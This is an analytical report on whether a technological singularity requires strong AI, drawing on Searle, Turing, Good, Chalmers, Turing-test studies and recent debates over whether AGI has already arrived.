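# Does a Singularity Require Strong AI, and Would Strong AI Matter Without One?

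## What strong AI and a singularity are, and three claims about them

Strong AI is machine intelligence that matches human intelligence across nearly all cognitive tasks. A technological singularity is a period in which technological change becomes so fast or so strange that earlier expectations fail. People have discussed the two together since the 1960s, mostly assuming that strong AI would cause the singularity. By late 2026, discussion of the singularity had spread well beyond futurists. In *Welcome to the singularity*, Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported for *Fortune* that Silicon Valley's leaders believe the turning point has come. In *Import AI 477*, Jack Clark (2026) printed a speech to an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok and wrote that the early stages of the singularity were evident.

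Three claims about strong AI are at issue:

1. Only building strong AI can settle whether it is feasible.
2. No technological singularity can happen without strong AI.
3. Strong AI would change the world even if no singularity followed.

Whether they hold depends a good deal on the words, and both terms have carried more than one meaning.

### Two senses of "strong AI"

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) used "strong AI" to name the thesis that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind". On this view, the computer literally understands things, and its program explains how people understand them. Searle contrasted this with weak AI, which treats the computer as a powerful tool for studying the mind.

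Searle argued against the thesis with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room. People outside pass in Chinese writing, along with English rules for matching one string of symbols to another by shape alone. The man follows the rules and passes symbols back. If the rules are good enough, his replies are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing the man lacks, so running a program is not enough for understanding. Some researchers at Berkeley replied that the man is only part of a system, which also includes the rulebook and scratch paper, and that the whole system does understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head without understanding Chinese.

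That argument is about what goes on inside the machine. It takes for granted that the machine's answers could be perfect.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of computing, instead used "strong AI" to mean machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), a digest of a *Forbes* article. He treated this as an engineering target. He estimated that a functional equivalent of the brain would need about 10 quadrillion calculations a second, and that this much computing would cost $1,000 by around 2020. In his view, the remaining controversy was over the algorithms.

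Either sense of strong AI can apply without the other. Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a customer storms out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger, it could infer that the customer had not eaten the hamburger. If the program literally understood the story, it would support strong AI in Searle's sense, even though it could do nothing beyond stories. A machine that did a research scientist's whole job by manipulating symbols, as the man in the room does, would be well on the way to strong AI in Kurzweil's sense, but if Searle is right it would understand nothing.

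From here on, this report uses "strong AI" in Kurzweil's sense, which most people now call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The three claims concern what a machine could do and what would follow, so Searle's argument doesn't affect them, whether or not it is sound.

Strong AI falls between narrow AI and superintelligence. Narrow AI can do only a limited range of tasks, however well it does them. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, beat the world champion but could only play chess. Superintelligence is an intellect, of any origin, that far exceeds the best humans in almost every domain.

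The line between these categories is not sharp. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that any overall intelligence score depends on how much weight each kind of task gets, and that different reasonable weightings can give very different results. The problem is worse for machines because their strengths and weaknesses differ from ours. The philosopher Susan Schneider reserves the term "strict AGI" for a system whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal person's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with her that a machine could become superintelligent without first becoming a strict AGI. At every stage of its development, it could be far better than people at some things and worse at others.

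The definition of strong AI matters for the second claim. If strong AI meant strict AGI, a singularity without it would be easy to imagine, because a few odd gaps in its abilities would be enough to disqualify the machine that started it. The looser standard of parity on nearly all cognitive tasks allows a few gaps, which makes the claim harder to refute on a technicality, though people could still argue about how many gaps are too many.

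### Three meanings of "singularity"

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Anders Sandberg (2009) quotes the passage in *An overview of models of technological singularity* as an early example of the idea. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down. For example, 1/x grows past every finite limit as x shrinks towards zero.

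Hardly anyone expects technological growth to become infinite. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil gives the 1/x example, then explains that the growth rates he has in mind would be enormous but finite. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he calls the word "singularity" a metaphor. Sandberg complains that some people have taken the term literally and so dismissed the whole subject as unphysical.

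Sandberg lists nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. One is nearly the reverse of the usual idea, since it refers to the moment when progress stops speeding up and begins to slow. The main meanings fall into three groups.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which intelligence creates technology that raises intelligence, so smarter designers produce still smarter designers at a rising pace. I. J. Good gave the best-known version in 1965, with machines as the designers, but the definition does not require machines. Yudkowsky (2007) describes people who use the added intelligence from brain-computer interfaces to design the next generation of interfaces. A summary on the Alignment Forum also allows for genetically altered humans.

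Other writers use "singularity" to mean a horizon, a point past which prediction fails. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote in 1993 of a point "where our old models must be discarded". They reason that nobody can foresee what a much cleverer mind will do. Yudkowsky's example is that you would have to play chess at Deep Blue's level to predict its moves. On this view, superhuman intellect creates the horizon, and Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, left open what form that intellect would take.

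The broadest meaning of "singularity" is a sharp acceleration of technology or economic growth, whatever the cause. Kurzweil's 2005 book defines it as a period when technology changes so quickly, and with such deep effects, that human life is permanently changed. Kahn reports a similar usage from Silicon Valley, in which AI drives change faster than people can keep up with.

The economist Robin Hanson measures acceleration by the growth rate of world output. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he compares the coming singularity with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. According to the Foresight Institute, he estimates that the growth rate rose about 250-fold with farming and about 60-fold with industry. If a new transition followed the same pattern, Hanson wrote in a passage that Econlib (2008) quotes, the world economy would go from doubling every 15 years or so to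 doubling in somewhere between a week and a month. His arithmetic is a little off, since dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives roughly three weeks and three months, but even doubling every three months would be unprecedented.

People often conflate these meanings, and Yudkowsky objects that the bolder versions contradict each other. If technology follows curves smooth enough for forecasters to date inventions decades ahead, then there is no horizon beyond which everything is unpredictable. The curve also wouldn't stay smooth once the designers were thinking at the speed of transistors.

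Whether a singularity needs strong AI can depend on what "singularity" means. By Hanson's measure, the Industrial Revolution was a singularity, or at least the same kind of event, and so was the start of farming about ten thousand years ago. Both happened without AI. If the word means a jump in growth, the second claim is therefore false.

If a singularity means an intelligence explosion, the Industrial Revolution was not one. Steam engines helped people build better steam engines, but they did not make engineers more intelligent, so the feedback loop did not increase intelligence itself. If a singularity means a horizon beyond which prediction fails, the answer is less clear. Hanson remarks that the modern economy would stupefy a Roman merchant, and nobody in 1700 could have described the world of 1900. But Vinge expects prediction to fail because a superior mind lies beyond the horizon,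 and the Industrial Revolution did not produce such a mind.

A defender of the second claim must therefore either drop the broad growth meaning of "singularity" or limit it to a future jump much larger or faster than the earlier ones. The claim is serious only if "singularity" means an intelligence explosion, Vinge's kind of horizon, or such a jump in growth.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

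Whichever definition is used, people often confuse sufficient conditions with necessary ones. A condition is sufficient for a result if the result always follows from it, and necessary if the result never happens without it. Heavy enough rain is sufficient to flood a cellar but not necessary, because a burst pipe will also flood it. Water is necessary for a flood but not sufficient, since a glassful won't flood a cellar.

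Write A for "strong AI exists" and S for "a singularity happens". Then "strong AI would cause a singularity" has the form

A → S

and it excludes only one situation, A without S. "Only strong AI could cause a singularity" has the form

S → A

and it excludes S without A. Neither follows from the other. The first statement is silent about worlds that have no strong AI, so someone can believe it completely and still expect a singularity to arrive by another road.

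Much of the famous writing on the subject argues that strong AI is sufficient for a singularity. Good argues that a machine that outdoes any human at every intellectual activity, including machine design, would lead to an intelligence explosion. Hanson writes that a revolutionary speedup in growth requires a remarkable enabling tool, and that human-level machine intelligence "would do nicely". He is saying that strong AI is one tool that would work. Neither argument supports the second claim, that nothing else would work.

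Searle also separates these two questions. The Chinese room argument, if it works, shows that a program is not sufficient for understanding. Searle says only that nobody has given a reason to think a program is necessary for understanding or contributes to it.

Necessity is also harder to establish than sufficiency. A writer can argue that strong AI would suffice by making one route plausible, but arguing that it is necessary means ruling out every other route, including any that nobody has thought of yet. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, mentions several paths to superintelligence other than more computing power, among them biological ones, networks and organisations, and the complete emulation of a human brain on a computer. The biological paths test necessity more clearly than brain emulation does, because an emulated brain would be a machine with a person's general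 abilities and so arguably strong AI, even though nobody designed its mind.

### Four possible worlds

There are four combinations of strong AI arriving or not and a singularity happening or not. In the table, "singularity" means an intelligence explosion, and the columns show whether strong AI exists when the explosion would begin. The timing matters because if people became superintelligent without strong AI, they could presumably build it soon afterwards, but it could not have been needed to start the explosion.

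| | Strong AI | No strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Singularity** | A laboratory builds a machine that can do any researcher's job. Copies of it design a better machine, which designs a better one again, and each round takes less time than the last. | Engineers with brain implants design better implants for themselves. After several rounds, no unaided person can follow their work, and the rounds are getting shorter. |
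| **No singularity** | Machines can do almost any mental work that people can, at about the same level. Better ones prove very hard to design, and progress stays gradual while the machines spread through offices, hospitals and laboratories. | Separate programs get better at translation, driving and reading X-rays. Nobody manages to build a general one, and the world economy goes on doubling every 15 years or so. |

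The second claim says that the top right-hand world cannot exist. It does not say that the top left-hand one will.

How much the implant story counts against the claim depends on what "cannot" means. If it means logically impossible, the story is enough to refute the claim, because it describes a singularity without strong AI and contains no contradiction. But many conceivable things could never happen in practice, so the practical version of the claim is more worth arguing about. It says that no other route would in fact raise intelligence far enough and fast enough to sustain the loop. The implant story is only the start of an answer to that. Someone would still have to show that each round of implants could make the next one easier, and that surgery, training and human lifetimes would not make the process too slow.

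The third claim is that life in the bottom left-hand world, which has strong AI but no singularity, would differ greatly from life in the bottom right-hand one. The claim requires only that strong AI could fail to set off an explosion, not that it will. If strong AI were strictly sufficient for a singularity, as the strongest form of Good's argument holds, the bottom left-hand cell would be empty and the third claim would not describe any possible world.

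A broader definition of "singularity" also leaves fewer cases in the same cell. If any very fast and deep change counts, then a world that strong AI transformed within a decade or two would move to the top row, and only the milder cases would stay in the bottom row. The third claim has the most possible cases to support it when "singularity" means an intelligence explosion, because a society can change a great deal without its machines designing ever better successors.

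The first claim is about whether any evidence short of a working machine could show that the left-hand column is achievable. It does not rule out any of the four worlds.

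## Turing's proposal to settle the question by building the machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that computers would one day converse well enough to pass for people much of the time. He spent most of the paper answering objections, and near the end he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments. He wrote that the "only really satisfactory support" for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and then running the experiment.

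The first claim, that only building strong AI can settle whether it is feasible, is a stronger version of Turing's remark. Turing was talking about support for a forecast, while the first claim is that nothing else could show whether strong AI is feasible or not.

### The imitation game and the forecast

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, he gives the woman's part to a man. The usual modern version sets a machine against a person. Typing hides voices and looks, while the questions can cover almost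 any subject. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet, an addition sum and a chess problem.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits (125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. This storage capacity was about 6,000 times that of the computer he was using in Manchester, which stored about 165,000 binary digits. He started from estimates that the brain stores 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, leaned towards the low end, and supposed that only a small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9.

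Turing expected the hardware to be easier than the programming. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if none of their work had to be discarded. He preferred to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it, trying one child machine after another and keeping the better ones. He compared this to evolution but thought it would be faster, because an experimenter who could trace a weakness to its cause would not have to wait for a chance mutation to fix it.

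### What one success or many failures would prove

To call strong AI feasible is to say that at least one machine people could construct would meet the standard. Turing framed his own question the same way. He was not asking whether every computer would do well in the game, or whether any computer of 1950 would, but "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well". Write C(m) for "people can construct machine m" and H(m) for "m matches human intelligence across nearly all cognitive tasks". Feasibility is then the statement

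∃m (C(m) ∧ H(m))

and a single working machine proves it. The denial is

∀m (C(m) → ¬H(m))

which covers every machine that anyone could ever construct. A failed project tests one design, or one family of designs, and leaves the rest alone. Building can therefore settle the question with a yes but never with a no.

Turing made a similar point about people who had seen thousands of machines, each good for one narrow purpose, and concluded that all machines must be that limited. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

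The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in *The Singularity* (2010) that many failed predictions about AI had not looked unreasonable when people made them, so their failure should significantly change our starting assumptions. He still thought that human-level AI would eventually prove possible. No machine had met Turing's standard by 2000, but this showed only that he was wrong about the timing, not that such a machine was impossible.

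The game itself is lopsided in the same way. Passing would count in favour of machine intelligence, but a machine that thinks quite unlike a person might fail only because it is a poor mimic. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that nobody need worry about it if a machine did learn to play well.

None of this shows that building the machine is the only way to settle the question. That would be true only if no argument could settle it, and people have offered arguments on both sides.

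### Arguments for feasibility without a machine

The human brain is a physical object with human-level intelligence, and Chalmers based two arguments on this fact. In both, "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries.

His emulation argument has three premises:

1. The brain is a machine, in the sense of a complex system whose parts interact according to laws.
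2. Before long, people will be able to emulate it, which means simulating its inner workings closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.
3. An emulation that behaves like a person would be AI.

It follows that there will be AI before long, unless a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest stops people from using their ability to build it.

The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without any intelligence or foresight. People have both, so they should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Turing had a similar reason for expecting his child machines to outpace evolution.

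A dualist can reject the first premise of the emulation argument by holding that something nonphysical helps drive the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for a kind that would block emulation, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled. Physics alone is not enough to support the second premise, because even if the brain obeys laws that a computer could simulate in principle, people may never get the measurements or computing power to simulate one.

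Chalmers concedes that evolution may have needed enormous luck to produce intelligence, or a history too complex for anyone to repeat. The worry about luck is hard to remove. Only creatures whose ancestors evolved intelligence can ask how likely that was, so we would observe that it had evolved whether the odds were good or terrible.

Birds showed that a body heavier than air could fly, but not that people could build an aeroplane, or when they would. Similarly, the brain gives anyone who isn't a dualist good reason to think that the laws of nature allow human-level intelligence in a machine. If "feasible" means only that the laws of nature allow it, the first claim is false, because we can answer the question now.

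If "feasible" means that engineers can do it with the time and money they will have, the two arguments give grounds for confidence but are far from proof. Chalmers himself thought in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half.

### Arguments that strong AI is impossible

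A sound proof of impossibility would also refute the first claim, since it would settle the question without anyone building a machine. The best-known attempt starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent logical system that is powerful enough contains statements nobody can prove or disprove within the system. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a human mind can see that such a statement is true but a machine following the system's rules cannot, so no machine is equal to a mind. The physicist Roger Penrose later argued along related lines that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If either argument is sound, no ordinary computer could do everything a mind can.

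Turing had replied to this kind of argument eleven years before Lucas published his. He accepted that for any computer there are yes-or-no questions that it will answer wrongly or never answer. But he pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect is free of such limits, and that people often give wrong answers too. He added that a person who finds a question one machine gets wrong has outdone only that machine, and another might be cleverer.

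Chalmers adds that even if Penrose's argument is right, it rules out only one sort of machine. If the brain uses special quantum processes, engineers might build a device that uses them too. The argument also seems to have little bearing on strong AI defined by capability, because a machine could fail on specially constructed questions about its own program and still match people on nearly all cognitive tasks.

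Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, that the brain is a complex system, and that nobody can build a mathematical model that predicts how a complex system will behave. If all three claims are true, strong AI is impossible, and so is any more intelligent machine.

The first step is doubtful, because Turing's child machine would not have been a copy of any brain. The last step confuses matching a system with predicting it. Turing's example of the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities, shows the difference. No digital computer could predict exactly what an analyser would print when asked for the value of π. But a digital computer could pick at random from 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable odds for each, and an interrogator would find it very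 difficult to tell the two machines apart. Similarly, a machine that did an accountant's work would not have to predict what any particular accountant would do next. If the difficulty lies in the mathematics we have now, better mathematics might remove it.

In 2024 van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offered a proof from complexity theory, the study of how the cost of a computation grows with the size of the problem. They define a task called AI-by-Learning. A learner gets samples of situations paired with what people do in them, and it has to find a program of limited length that behaves acceptably a little more often than chance would:

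Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is the program's response to situation s, B_s is the set of human-like responses to s, and B is the set of all possible responses. The margin ε(n) may shrink as the situations get larger, but not too quickly. This standard is far below real human ability. They argue that a learner that could meet it could also solve a problem that mathematicians already consider intractable: distinguishing a data source that some short program predicts perfectly from one that no short program predicts much better than a coin toss. If they are right, even this poor imitation of people is infeasible for large enough problems.

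Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, found a gap in the proof. The proof requires a learner that works on any source of data, but a learner that imitates people has to work only on human behaviour, which is highly structured. A chess player's moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. If the data can come from anywhere, the theorem shows only that some functions are impossible to learn efficiently, which was already well known.

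Guerzhoy also replaces human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same steps then lead to the conclusion that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs, although machines had been doing so since 2012.

He does not claim to have shown that strong AI is feasible, and he leaves open whether someone could repair the proof. They would have to define "human-like" exactly and account for how some learning methods suit some kinds of data. Even then, the proof would cover only machines that learn from examples of human behaviour, not emulated brains.

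So an argument could in principle answer the question in the negative, which building a machine never can, but none of these arguments has done so. The ImageNet example also shows why a working machine has a special standing. Any proof that nobody can build something that already exists must contain a mistake.

### Machines that pass the Turing test

For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran Turing's experiment on two groups: 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people recruited online through Prolific. In each round, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the human. In an earlier study where interrogators talked to only one partner, they took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time. Having a real person to compare with should make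 it harder for the machine to pass.

Jones and Bergen tested two newer language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Each played some games with a short instruction to pass as human and others with a longer one that gave it the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and doesn't know much about the world. For comparison, they included GPT-4o and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI system as the human over 1,023 games.

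| AI system | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50%. With the persona, GPT-4.5 scored well above 50%, so interrogators found it more convincing than the humans. Turing predicted only that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time, which requires the machine to fool them at least 30% of the time.

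ELIZA came within three points of that mark with the online participants, so the mark looks like a poor measure of intelligence. Many who chose ELIZA as the human did so because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

The interrogators mostly didn't test intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the more reliable reasons for judging a witness human was that it didn't know something any AI would know. Turing had expected his machine to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes so that its accuracy wouldn't give it away. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test directly measures how humanlike a machine is, and that intelligence alone is no longer enough to pass it.

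The result fulfills Turing's forecast 25 years late, but it doesn't establish strong AI, because a five-minute chat covers only a small part of what people can do. No score would have satisfied Searle, since the man in the Chinese room also gives perfect answers, but his objection is about whether a machine understands, not what it can do.

### Whether strong AI already exists

Building the machine settles the question only if people can agree that the attempt succeeded. By 2026, some researchers thought it had, and others strongly disagreed.

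Four academics at the University of California, San Diego, made the fullest case that it had, in a commentary in *Nature* in early 2026. They were Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests) and David Danks. According to Erika Johnson, writing for the university, they sort the evidence into three levels. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy, the second is gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discoveries. They argue that language models had reached the first two levels, and that hardly any human reaches the third.

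They also argue that people hold machines to unfair standards, since a person doesn't have to be infallible or good at everything to count as intelligent. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their reply to the complaint that language models have no goals of their own. They picture the Oracle of Delphi as answering only when asked, and they would still call it intelligent. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* earlier compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but already general-purpose.

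The San Diego group starts from a definition very close to the one used here, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Daniel Story, a reader of Daily Nous, pointed out that the group doesn't stick to it. When critics say that some of those tasks need a body, the group calls the demand anthropocentric, although its own definition measures machines against humans. Olympiad medals also don't show that a machine can do "almost all" tasks. A medal is evidence of great ability in one field, and although people with that ability can usually do many ordinary things as well, the same doesn't follow for a machine.

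Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to measure ordinary abilities. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten areas worth 10% each, including mathematics, reasoning, vision and several kinds of memory, and adapt tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. These scores are more than a year old, and newer models are much more capable.

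The total score depends on weighting the ten areas equally, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. They warn that a system could score 90% and still be crippled by amnesia. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a flat checklist treats such a gap as a minor loss of points, when a system that can't retain anything new may not be generally intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) is more favourable on one point, which is that nobody can quietly drop the areas a favoured system fails, because all ten come from earlier psychology.

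The two sides could disagree, for example, about a machine that can't form lasting memories. A person with severe amnesia can still reason, talk and solve problems, and few of us would deny that he is intelligent. But he couldn't do most jobs, because he would never learn his way around them. A machine with the same deficit falls short of the standard of nearly all cognitive tasks, however well it performs in a single session. The rise in scores from 27% to 57% in about two years also bears on the first claim, because it is evidence that strong AI is feasible and comes from machines that were not themselves strong AI.

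Other critics think no list of achievements could be enough. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that the San Diego group mistakes performance on tests for the ability to cope with novelty. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models answered confidently. This difference in ability counts against the models on any definition.

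Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, allows that AGI is possible in principle, but says that establishing it would require evidence that a system's behaviour goes beyond what its known mechanism can explain. By that standard, building a machine might never settle the question, because every working machine has some mechanism, and the better its makers understood that mechanism, the weaker the case for calling the machine intelligent would become.

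The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, makes a stronger objection to judging intelligence by behaviour. A big enough table of prepared answers could, in principle, respond to any typed question as a person would, but nobody would call the table intelligent. This is an objection to Turing's test as a definition of intelligence. It matters less if strong AI is defined by what it can do, because a table that could do nearly all cognitive work would change the world as much as a thinking machine would.

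Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. He would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The system couldn't have picked up the answer from its training data. But almost no human could pass this test, so a failure would not show that the system fell short of ordinary human intelligence.

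His co-founder Shane Legg calls a lower threshold "Minimal AGI" and has given machines at least an even chance of reaching it by 2028. His forecast implies that machines have not yet reached even this threshold, while the San Diego group called the conclusion that machines already have general intelligence "straightforward".

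## Good's ultraintelligent machine and the argument from strong AI to an explosion

The best-known argument about what would happen if someone built what everyone agreed was strong AI comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to something Good wrote in 1959, but it became famous through his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

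Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass people at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and there would be an intelligence explosion.

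Good called the explosion unquestionable and the machine the last invention people need ever make. Vinge quotes the passage with Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Later writers often drop this condition.

There is a gap between the last two steps, because a machine could be better than people at design and still be unable to improve on itself. Chalmers argues that if people designed the machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. But it can design something better than that, so it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. This shows only that each machine can be better than the last, and the improvements might get smaller and smaller.

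Good also starts above the level of strong AI, with a machine that is already superintelligent. Strong AI only matches people, so anyone arguing from strong AI to an explosion has to show that it leads to a superintelligent machine.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers distinguishes three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

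1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Soon after" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. The brain emulation and evolutionary arguments support the first premise. The other two premises connect strong AI to superintelligence.

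Chalmers calls the second the extension premise. It depends on whether people build AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at reproducing doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. Machine learning looks more promising, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Chalmers thinks even emulations would help people find an extendible method, for example by running on faster hardware.

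The third premise, which he calls the amplification premise, is a repaired version of Good's argument. It relies on a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Let Iₙ be the intelligence of the nth machine and Dₙ the intelligence of the best machine it could design. If each machine is δ times as intelligent as its designer, where δ is greater than 1, then

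Dₙ ≥ δDₙ₋₁ ≥ δIₙ

The first inequality is the proportionality thesis. The second holds because the previous machine designed the nth one, so the best machine it could design is at least as intelligent as the nth. Each machine can therefore produce a successor at least δ times as intelligent as itself. If δ is 1.1, intelligence grows by 10% each round and a hundredfold in 49 rounds.

The result depends on the gains not shrinking. If they fall from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and keep halving, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

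### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

A machine could also get faster without getting any more intelligent. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a loop in which human-level machines design faster processors, run on them, and so finish the next design sooner. Suppose each doubling of speed takes two years of the designers' own thinking time. The first takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The total is

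2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

In the mathematical model, speed exceeds every finite level before the four years end, which makes this a finite-time singularity. Real machines would reach physical limits first.

Chalmers counts this as a speed explosion, which is logically independent of an intelligence explosion. Machines could become more intelligent while each generation took as long to design as the last, or a machine of fixed ability could run faster and faster. If both happened, each generation would be more intelligent than the last and arrive sooner.

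### Whether the argument makes strong AI sufficient or necessary

Even if Chalmers is right, strong AI is sufficient for an explosion only if there are no defeaters. Disasters or bans could still intervene after strong AI is built, and machines more intelligent than people might decide that creating successors was not in their interests. Chalmers considers lack of motivation and deliberate prevention the most likely obstacles. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American military wouldn't try to stop the development of such machines, for fear that a foreign power would create them first.

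The argument leaves open whether strong AI is necessary. Chalmers describes another route, in which people start the same kind of loop by enhancing their brains through drugs, surgery, genetic changes, education or implants.

He stipulates, however, that people with implants or other nonbiological parts in their cognitive systems count as artificial, so the most intelligent of them would count as AI+. This helps his argument, but using it to defend the second claim would settle part of the question by definition. An engineer enhanced this way would still get most of her intelligence from her own brain, so she would be a case of intelligence amplification. If people like her set off an explosion, it would have started without strong AI.

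Chalmers doubts that such an explosion would get far while it depended on a biological brain, which is slow and may have an architecture that limits improvement. He suspects that enhancement would be "at best a first stage", before people replaced the biological part or designed entirely new systems. So an explosion might start without strong AI but need it to finish.

Natural gains in human intelligence look slower still. Average IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect. In a 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers noted that this would add only 90 points in 300 years, perhaps enough for AI+ levels of intelligence but nowhere near AI++.

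Machines below the human level might also start a loop of self-improvement. Chalmers points out that the capacity that improves itself could be programming ability rather than general intelligence, if better programmers can write still better programmers. His theoretical example is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a self-improving program, though in 2012 he noted that its implementation lagged far behind the theory. He didn't think it obvious that any system less intelligent than people could sustain the process, but his argument doesn't rule it out.

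### The complexity brake

Some sceptics have reasoned as if strong AI were necessary for a singularity. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued against Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity around 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argue that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. They think none of these is likely by 2045, and conclude that there will be no singularity by then.

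Allen and Greaves expected slow progress mainly because of what they called the complexity brake. The more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more complicated their theories become. Faster computers don't remove this difficulty, and a scan of the brain wouldn't either, because a working model also requires knowing how each part behaves.

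If the brake works as they describe, it delays strong AI. It delays the singularity too only if there can be no singularity without strong AI, which is the second claim. Assuming this was fair against Kurzweil, whose own forecast relied on human-level machines, but the argument doesn't rule out other routes to a singularity. A commenter in the forum thread *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* made this objection at the time, saying Allen was too focused on replicating human intelligence as a prerequisite.

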